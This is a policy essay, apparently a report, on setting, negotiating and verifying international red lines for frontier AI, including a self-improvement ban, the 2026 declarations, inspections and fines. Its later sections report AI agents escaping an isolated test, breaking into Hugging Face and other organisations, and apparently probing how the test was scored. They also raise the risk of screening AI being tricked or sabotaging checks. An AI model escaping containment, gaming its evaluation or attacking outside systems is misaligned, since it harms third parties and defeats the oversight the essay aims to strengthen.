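A red line on self-improvement needs a test before the company uses a new model in its own research. A model that builds its own successor may never leave the company, and unreleased models were behind the acceleration that METR measured. The survey is a poor guide to this timing, though its order of preference makes sense for a chatbot. The experts most wanted tests before deployment (1.46) and at regular intervals (1.41), with less support for testing during training (0.83) and less still for testing before training (0.46).

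### State the exceptions

A red line can't have an exception for large benefits, so its exceptions should define in advance what the line doesn't cover. For example, the World Economic Forum's ban on physical attacks by AI systems would "possibly" exempt military uses that comply with the laws of war.

The self-improvement line needs an exception for testing. The only direct way to find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer is to let it try, and a ban with no exceptions would forbid the test. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The exception should therefore cover only tests that are run on computers with no outside connection and watched by someone who can shut them down.

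The rule should exempt small experiments, because developers run thousands of them and a person can't examine each one properly. A minimum size, perhaps 1% of the computing power the company used for its largest model, would exempt most of them. An AI system could still discover a better training method through small experiments, but the company couldn't use that method in a large model until a person had examined the design. To stop a developer from splitting one large run into 200 small ones, the rule should count runs that contribute to the same model as a single run.

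Governments will also ask to exempt national security. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Such an exemption would be a serious mistake in a red line on self-improvement, because secret state projects are among the most likely to cross it. A government that wants secrecy could instead let inspectors with security clearance check the project.

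### Set a review date

The survey's experts wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), which Schuett and colleagues took to mean frequently updated. But each update gives developers a chance to weaken a line. Regulators can avoid this by separating the prohibition from the indicators used to check it. The ban on self-improvement without human approval can stay the same for decades, while an agency changes the size limit, the test set-up and the pass mark.

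Those details can go out of date quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was below 1%. Six months later, in the most favourable set-up, the test was nearly useless for telling strong models apart. A yearly review would be too slow for such a test, so the agency should also have to review a test as soon as any model scores above, say, 90%.

If the agency misses its deadline, the old indicator should stay in force. An interim limit on training can lapse by default, but a red line should not, because red lines are only worth having where the harm is enormous. Letting one lapse by accident would be worse than keeping an outdated test for a few months.

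With these choices, the IDAIS line becomes something like this:

1. A developer may not start a training run above the size limit until two named people, each with the power to refuse, have examined and approved its design in writing. It may not let an AI system run copies of itself where nobody can shut them down.
2. Accredited testers compare the approvals with computer logs and plant flaws for the reviewers to find. They report everything to a regulator.
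3. If AI leads more than 10% of a developer's research, by a definition that the regulator writes, the testers visit every month. They also test each new model before the company uses it for research.
4. The only exceptions are sealed tests and small experiments.
5. The regulator reviews the numbers every year, or sooner if a test stops working. Only the legislature can change the prohibition.

If the regulator's definition resembled Anthropic's, the company would already be past the early-warning line. It might well comply with the prohibition, since METR found people still in control. But nobody outside the company knows how many planted flaws its reviewers would catch.

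This version is narrower than what the scientists in Beijing asked for, because it would allow AI to improve at any speed as long as people kept up. Someone who thinks the speed itself is dangerous would have to add a limit on the rate of progress, and checking that limit would again depend on an estimate with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

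## Getting states to agree on red lines

A country can put the red line on self-improvement into its own law, but that law will not stop a developer abroad. Before they negotiate the wording, governments that want the line to apply everywhere have to choose between a political declaration and a treaty. They also have to decide whether to wait for every state or start with the willing ones, whether to make decisions by consensus or by majority, and whether to negotiate one red line at a time or several together.

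### A declaration or a treaty

A political declaration is a promise without legal force. Leaders can sign it as soon as they agree on the words, and their successors can drop it just as quickly. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and ratification usually requires a vote in the legislature. The US Senate, for example, must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority. A treaty suits a prohibition meant to last for decades, while a declaration works better when a technology changes faster than legislatures can ratify treaties.

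A declaration can still contain a red line. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, after the United States and the Soviet Union had each said they had no intention of doing so. The resolution had no legal force, but four years later the two countries and many others made the ban binding in the Outer Space Treaty. Starting with a declaration let them agree on the prohibition first and work out the rest later.

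### What governments signed in autumn 2026

On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

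The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign that day, though the call stayed open to other leaders. The call says that AI must remain under human control but does not prohibit anything. The proposed institution is the closest it comes to a red line, meaning a limit that triggers a response. But the response would be a meeting, and the leaders only asked states to explore the idea.

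The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), also known as the Paris Call, came out of Emmanuel Macron's meeting on 9 November and is more detailed. Its signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share information about serious incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use.

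The declaration's mention of internal use is valuable because the EU's AI Act mostly leaves it out. But developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". And a developer that installs a shutdown mechanism has kept its promise even if it never uses the mechanism, because the declaration doesn't say when a model must be shut down. The declaration contains no prohibitions and, as Stanciuc pointed out, no shared limits on risk.

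Counts of the Paris signatories differ. The Dutch government lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, while Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. Some early reports gave seven companies, which matches the number whose leaders took part, according to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

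Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Its Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), which mentions no signatories or prohibition. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states at the summit for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. He wants the framework within a year. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the summit aimed to find common principles that each country could adapt to its own system, not to produce a treaty or binding rules.

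The July incidents helped bring all this about. The September call cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. Some experts had predicted that only a cross-border crisis would make states cooperate. The break-in at Hugging Face was a mild crisis of this kind, and it led to several declarations in ten weeks but no ban.

### Every state or a willing group

The declarations of the last two years differ widely in how many countries signed them:

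| Declaration | Countries | United States | China | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | 61 | No | Signed | None |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | 86 | Signed | Signed | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 at publication | No | No | None |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 on the Dutch list | No | No | None |

The New Delhi statement is the only one of the four declarations that both the United States and China signed. It contained no concrete commitments, and critics called it too generic to protect anyone, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. But four declarations are too few to prove that detail keeps the big countries from signing. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a fairly general text at the Paris summit, where its vice president, J. D. Vance, warned against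 regulation that could hold back AI, as Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reported.

It makes sense to involve every state, because people everywhere will live with the consequences of frontier AI and a developer could move to a country that stayed out. Guterres, quoted by allAfrica, said the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July was the first time 111 of the participating countries had discussed the subject. Many could do little to enforce an agreement, though. According to Mediafax, a UN envoy said in Bridgetown that rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six.

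A group of willing states can move faster and write a stricter text than a negotiation that includes every state. The 1997 landmine treaty began this way. But the group's members remain vulnerable to states that don't join. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic countries recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined. The problem is worse for frontier AI because the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a treaty without those two countries would bind almost nobody who is building the most capable systems.

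Macron partly avoided this problem by inviting companies to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta and xAI are not on the Dutch list. A company's signature doesn't bind its government, and competitors that don't sign gain an advantage if the company keeps its promise.

### Consensus in Geneva

The Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", are the closest test of whether states can agree on a red line by a deadline. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

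This target became less ambitious over time. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes the target in one place as a binding deal in 2026 and in another as the start of negotiations, but states achieved neither.

Before the November conference, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible agreement but not on whether it would be legally binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block the proposal. Russia's procedural objections also led to the loss of several formal meetings that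 week.

On 21 November, after talking through the night, the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The accord need not be binding, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the talks, called this a "concrete result" that will help decide which weapons to ban and which to regulate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

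The previous review conference, in 2021, ended similarly. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits, and that the members sent the subject back to the experts. The US delegation said it preferred a non-binding text.

Consensus among many states is hard to reach even when each one is unlikely to object. Suppose each of 128 states has a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that none objects is 0.99^128, or about 28%. Two states that each have a 20% chance of refusing would both agree 64% of the time (0.8²). Real states don't act independently, and small ones rarely want to block a text alone, but persuading two reluctant powers can still be easier than keeping 128 mostly willing states together.

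The deadline didn't help much either. Deadlines put pressure on states that would lose from having no agreement, but Russia, the United States and Israel can keep developing these weapons if talks fail. Brazil and Austria had more to lose from failure, so they had more reason to accept a weak text. A deadline for red lines on frontier AI would have the same flaw unless the leading states also lost something by missing it.

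States can agree on a ban by consensus when no major power badly wants what it would prohibit. They banned blinding lasers this way in 1995, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. China has supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but its definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, which few armies would want.

States may find some AI red lines easier to agree on than the limits on autonomous weapons discussed in Geneva. An autonomous weapon is useful to the army that owns it, while an AI system that escapes human control endangers its owner too. Red lines on surveillance or cyberattacks, which governments value, would probably be about as hard to agree on as limits on autonomous weapons.

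### Deciding by majority

When states decide by majority vote, no single state can block the decision. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, even though Russia voted against it. But the Assembly can't force a state to join a treaty.

Two earlier treaties illustrate the trade-off. In 1996, a negotiating body that works by consensus could not adopt a ban on all nuclear tests because India objected. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty still has no legal force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several, including the United States, China and India, never have. The 1997 landmine conference could make decisions by a two-thirds majority. It kept the ban strict by refusing the exceptions the United States wanted, partly for the mines in Korea, and the United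 States did not join.

Consensus tends to keep powerful states in the negotiations but weaken the text, while majority voting tends to produce a stronger text but lose some of those states. A landmine ban could do a lot of good without the United States because many other countries used mines, but a ban on dangerous AI training could do far less without it. For AI, a majority vote is more useful for starting talks or recording how many governments want a particular ban than for adopting the ban itself.

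### One red line or several

Negotiators also have to decide how much one agreement should cover. By 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent years failing to agree on inspections for a ban on all nuclear tests. They then left out underground tests, the hardest to detect, and in under two weeks agreed to ban the rest. Underground testing went on for decades, but the treaty reduced radioactive fallout, and more than 100 countries signed it within months.

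A package can succeed where a single line would fail. The Chinese government might dislike a ban on releasing open models that help people make biological weapons, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. The American government might dislike a ban on self-improvement, because American companies are ahead in automating their research. Suppose each government gives each ban a score, where a negative total means that it refuses to sign:

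| Proposal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous open models | +3 | −2 |
| Ban on self-improvement | −2 | +3 |
| Both bans together | +1 | +1 |
| Both, plus a third ban that scores +1 and −2 | +2 | −1 |

Each of the first two bans would be refused by one of the two governments if proposed alone, but both governments would sign the two together. Adding the third ban would make China refuse the whole package. A proposed treaty on human cloning failed in this way after some countries insisted that it also cover medical research.

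It seems best to start with a single red line that no major power has a strong reason to cross, and to save package deals for bans that would burden some states more than others.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese leaders have agreed on one red line. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022.

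The Lima agreement is a single sentence in the two governments' accounts of a meeting, with no inspections and no definition of human control. A president with six minutes to decide could rely entirely on an AI system's report of incoming missiles and still comply with it. The agreement is still a useful precedent because the two most important states accepted a limit on AI without waiting for anyone else.

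In September 2026 the two governments sounded far apart. Donald Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). American officials at the UN then opposed a global regulator. Guterres had asked the countries furthest ahead in AI to exchange information and agree on some common guardrails.

China is publicly more open to global rules. Since 2023 its government has supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, though China risks little by supporting one in principle while the United States is opposed. The September call was for states to explore such an institution, but China was not among the first signatories. It may object to outside verification or prefer an institution it helped design. In 2025 it proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

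The US and Chinese governments talk to each other. After Xi and Trump met, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

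A dialogue gives states a place to negotiate red lines but does not itself set any. The one that led up to the nuclear statement suggests the likely pace. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the statement followed that November. The two sides took a year to agree on one sentence that neither had much reason to oppose. At the same pace, the new dialogue would produce its first red line in autumn 2027, but a limit on training would be much harder to agree on.

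### What middle powers already forbid

If the two leading states move slowly, other countries could in theory build an agreement from bans they already have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) looks for such bans in the European Union and 19 countries, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. It calls these jurisdictions middle powers because they host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use the models.

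From 8 June to 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, bills, guidance and national strategies. They recorded each relevant provision separately and noted whether it was binding and on whom. If a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that too. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The team left out voluntary promises by companies. It also left out military and national security rules, because governments often don't publish them.

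The researchers found 127 prohibitions and sorted them by target:

| Target of the prohibition | Number | Legally binding | Names a way to detect breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use of AI | 90 | About half | About half |
| A capability | 24 | A fifth | Two-fifths |
| A harmful outcome | 13 | Not given | Not given |

International campaigners mostly want to ban dangerous capabilities, while middle powers mostly ban uses, which regulators can punish only after they happen. More than half of the 127 prohibitions don't specify how anyone would detect a breach, and the share is highest among flat bans, at 27 of 39. None of the 127 defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

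Schwab and colleagues then compared the prohibitions with two lists of dangers. The six areas that the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* identified cover 43% of the prohibitions, or about 55. The areas from The Future Society's Athens Roundtable cover 54%, or about 69. These are shares of prohibitions, not of countries. The Athens figure is higher mainly because that list includes human rights and justice, which adds eight AI Act bans on practices such as scraping facial images.

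Even where states' rules overlap, they mostly cover the less catastrophic areas. The team found one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Bans related to loss of control were more common, but nearly three-quarters came from the United Arab Emirates, in ethics guidelines and similar texts. An official framework in New South Wales limits self-replication, and India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions. These rules don't share a threshold, so an international drafter could not simply merge them.

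The study probably makes the gap in national law look larger than it is. It counts rules aimed at general-purpose AI, but many countries already make it a crime to develop a biological weapon with any tool. Those laws apply to a person who uses a chatbot to develop one, but they mostly don't cover whether a company may build or release a model that could help.

### Market access as a bargaining tool

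Middle powers cannot license a foreign developer's training runs, but they can refuse to let it sell to their citizens. Macron argued in a message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain market access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a condition of sale should be that a government can cut off a model in an emergency.

This kind of pressure has worked before. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.

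Whether countries could use access to their markets to spread an AI rule abroad would depend on what the rule requires. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies can easily satisfy European paperwork rules without changing anything elsewhere. They can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documents. A ban on a capability, however, would force a company to change the model, make a separate version or leave the market. Market access gives countries less influence over internal use, because a developer can use a model in its own research without selling it anywhere. A group of buyer countries would have to threaten to block the company's other products, and few governments would want to give those up.

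### Would a global pact delay enforcement?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that studies automated decision-making, criticises the push for a global pact, arguing that it would delay enforcement of existing law. Diplomats can talk for years, and a government under pressure to act can point to the talks instead. The Geneva talks give this worry some support. The European Commission's evaluation unit for frontier models is also short of staff, and if the Commission sent its few technical experts to draft a pact, they would have less time to enforce the AI Act.

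The reply is that for the worst dangers there is often little AI law to enforce. Middle powers have almost no AI-specific bans on help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and only 22% of all the provisions Schwab and colleagues recorded were in binding law. European law also can't stop a developer in California or Hangzhou from training a dangerous model for its own use. And governments can enforce and negotiate at the same time. In the Paris Declaration, signatories promise to comply with national authorities' safety standards.

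Nobody has shown that the declarations of 2026 delayed any enforcement. When the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems in July, it cited missing standards and authorities, not international talks. AlgorithmWatch's criticism is most convincing when applied to governments that have good laws but neglect them. Those governments should hire inspectors before they send delegations. The criticism is less convincing as a reason to give up on a pact, which could reduce the risk of delayed enforcement by requiring countries to keep enforcing their own laws during the talks. Schwab and colleagues similarly suggest that countries close gaps in their own laws before they agree on which capabilities to prohibit.

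### The end-2026 deadline

The *Global Call* asked governments to reach an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December, and no scheduled event was likely to produce an agreement before the year ended. The September call and the Paris Declaration contain no prohibition. Guterres, who leaves office on 31 December, wants his framework by late 2027, and the talks on autonomous weapons run to 2028. The United States and China share only one red line, and it predates the campaign.

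During the year, more governments began saying that frontier AI needs outside testing and that serious incidents should be reported across borders, and two leading developers signed a text about shutting down their own models. A new deadline would be more useful if it came with a specific sentence for governments to accept or reject. The most realistic candidate is probably the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, with a clearer definition of human control and an invitation to Russia, India and the other nuclear powers to join. This would not address self-improving AI, but it would test whether other countries will adopt a red line that two countries have already agreed on.

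## Checking compliance and responding to a breach

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons does not provide for inspections, so neither government could show that the other had broken it. A red line needs someone who can detect violations and a response that deters them.

### Declared and hidden work

An inspector has to confirm that a developer's declared work is what the developer claims, and then look for work it hasn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of doing this. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

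The technical methods could eventually show in detail what a chip has been doing. But some of the devices do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the methods until engineers solve several open problems. Governments could start interviews and whistleblower programmes much sooner, though a loyal or frightened employee may say nothing. Inspectors could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a breach, as in nuclear non-proliferation, so that a developer could not hide one simply by refusing an inspection.

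### Registered training runs

IDAIS asked governments to register training runs above certain thresholds. A developer would report what it plans to train, on which chips and for how long, and an inspector could compare the report with what the chips can do. For example, if 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, their daily total is:

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 operations

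In 60 days the chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the developer registered a run of 10^25 operations over that time, inspectors should ask what the chips did with the other half of their capacity. Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared training to see whether they get the same result.

Registration misses anything below the threshold, including most experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a developer usually needs a bigger run to learn which ones are worth using. Registration is more likely to catch that run.

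### Evaluators inside companies

The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at AI developers. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September could play a similar role, although no law requires either company to keep them. Someone with an employee's access can see unreleased models, read internal records and ask staff why they made a decision.

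A small team of evaluators can't read everything that thousands of AI agents produce. Scher suggests having an AI system screen all of a company's code and report only possible breaches, which would also protect trade secrets. The evaluators would have to make sure that nobody could trick the screening system and that it wouldn't sabotage the check.

Evaluators also can't inspect a project they don't know about, but an employee might report it to them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their tips, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes a similar scheme for secret AI projects, perhaps with asylum for the whistleblower's family.

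The value of a whistleblowing scheme depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each of them independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 500 people would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret for the year (0.99^500), but one with 50 people would have about a 60% chance. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people. The chance that each person reports can also be far lower than 1%, as it evidently was in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

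### Incident reports

Incident reporting works only if the developer notices the incident and admits to it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A legal deadline that started when a developer discovered an incident would not have made OpenAI report before then, because it didn't know its agents were involved.

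Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The Financial Express reported that both companies had briefed the European Commission by the end of July.

A better rule would also require developers to keep logs of what their agents do outside the company's network and to search those logs regularly. Victims should be able to report attacks to the same regulator, which could then match an unexplained attack with a developer's logs.

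### Hidden data centres

Governments can look for undeclared sites from space, but the chance of finding one depends on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites by the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The last column below is calculated using the speed assumed above.

| Chips | Power | What a satellite would show | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
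|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

One automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records have a similar limit, because a small data centre uses no more power than many ordinary businesses.

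A 10 MW limit would leave a large gap under a strict treaty. One draft agreement prohibits training above 10^24 operations, which 1,000 chips could reach in 29 days. Developers might also combine several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training could make even small clusters useful for large runs.

The figures above assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

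New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the memory they need, and one makes the most advanced manufacturing machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, hidden sites would have to rely on chips bought before the agreement. Governments could start tracking chips before they agree on a red line, so that fewer are untracked when it takes effect.

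States that have a right to inspect might not use it. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none ever has. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the government that asked for it.

### From disclosure to sabotage

Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss what should happen after inspectors detect a breach. Governments and companies have several options:

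| Response | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishing what the developer did | Works only if customers, investors or voters care |
| Restricted access | Limiting a model to approved users | Doesn't prevent theft or misuse inside the company |
| Fine | Taking money from the developer | A rich company can treat it as a cost |
| Suspension | Stopping sales or training | Also hurts customers who rely on the model |
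| Sabotage | Disabling another country's project | Could start a war |

Criminal charges belong somewhere between fines and sabotage in severity. Scher guesses that a treaty backed by credible criminal penalties would cut frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

A threat deters only if the target believes the other side will carry it out. Few people would believe a government that threatened to bomb a data centre over a late incident report, because the attack would harm the government far more than the late report did. A moderate threat can be more believable if it takes effect automatically. Participants in The Future Society's Athens Roundtable suggested restrictions that would start when AI reached set levels of capability, so that no official would need the courage to impose them.

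Severe penalties for small breaches also weaken the deterrent against larger ones. When English law hanged people for stealing either a sheep or a lamb, a thief risked no greater punishment by taking the sheep. Similarly, a developer that faced closure for a paperwork error would have little more to lose by hiding a forbidden training run. Penalties should therefore increase with the harm, and the harshest should be kept for the most serious breaches.

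### The EU's bans and fines

The EU's AI Act is the best working example, because it combines absolute prohibitions with fines. Article 5 bans practices such as:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, or exploiting their age or disability
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their personality alone
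- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet
- reading employees' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons

Some of the bans have exceptions, such as limited police use of live face recognition. The Omnibus added bans on sexual images, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. A provider of general-purpose models that fails to meet its own duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3%. In both cases, the higher amount applies to large companies.

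These limits don't match the size of the dangers. Article 5 doesn't mention AI that carries out cyberattacks or escapes human control. The Act covers those risks through a provider's duty to assess and reduce them, so a developer that failed to prevent a catastrophe would face a lower maximum fine than an employer that monitored its workers' emotions. The lower limit gives the EU less power over the most dangerous systems, though it may still make sense because a duty to reduce risk is vaguer than a ban and easier to break by mistake.

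The European Commission and national authorities also divide responsibility for enforcement. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It also supervises AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, while national authorities deal with most other systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Besides demanding access to models, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale.

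### What a fine deters

For a company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion. If the company has a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected cost of a breach is $0.75 billion. A breach that earns $1 billion is then worth the risk, unless the company also fears lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

| Chance of getting caught | Expected cost of a 3% fine | Expected cost of a 7% fine |
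|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.15 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 50% | $0.75 billion | $1.75 billion |
| 90% | $1.35 billion | $3.15 billion |

These are maximum fines, and regulators often impose smaller ones. Better inspection can help as much as a larger fine. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% adds $0.6 billion to the expected cost without any change in the law.

A law could also take away whatever the company gained from the breach. Let *p* be the chance of getting caught, *G* the gain and *F* the fine. The company keeps *G* if nobody catches it and pays only *F* if somebody does, so the breach loses money on average when:

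(1 − *p*) × *G* < *p* × *F*, or *G* < *pF* / (1 − *p*)

If regulators confiscate a company's gain from a breach and also fine it $1.5 billion, a 50% chance of detection deters any breach worth less than $1.5 billion, twice the threshold with the fine alone. A 90% chance deters breaches worth up to $13.5 billion. But regulators would have to calculate the gain, which is difficult if the company used the forbidden model only for its own research.

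Suspension can cost more than the maximum fine. If the company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, three months without sales there would cost it $2.5 billion. A suspension would also leave European businesses without a tool they may depend on, so the Commission might hesitate to order one. A developer with no sales would lose no revenue from a suspension, and its maximum fine would be €15 million regardless of how much it had raised from investors.

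The penalty for a breach should be lower if the company reports it than if it hides it. A company that discovers its own breach compares the penalty for reporting it with the expected penalty for hiding it. In the example with a 50% chance of detection, reporting makes financial sense only if the fine for a reported breach is below $0.75 billion.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model would reach the Critical level for cyber-offence in its Preparedness Framework. Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at that level.

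Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers gets the model's full cyber capabilities.

This may have complied with OpenAI's own rule, which required it to halt development only until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided that the model was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders can test whether the public version refuses dangerous requests, but they can't easily check whether a thief could steal the full model or what the company's own agents do with it.

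OpenAI's Critical level worked as a threshold for extra precautions, not as a red line. The IDAIS statement sets a stricter standard, ruling out systems "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". If OpenAI assessed Astra correctly, the model probably crosses that line, because limiting who can use it doesn't remove the ability.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in cross a line?

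The July break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. The agents got out of the isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test. According to METR's August investigation, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

This was clearly a cyberattack, and the agents acted on their own in the sense that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. It is less clear whether the attack caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", because IDAIS gives no amount and nobody has published a reliable total for the losses. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over the break-in, which may eventually produce a figure.

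The line covers what a system is "able to" do, so a system can cross it without causing a large loss. Agents that can break into one company could probably cause a serious loss at another. The best reading is that the break-in is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents had crossed the line, although the attack itself may not have caused a large enough loss to count. Someone who thinks the wording requires actual damage could reasonably disagree.

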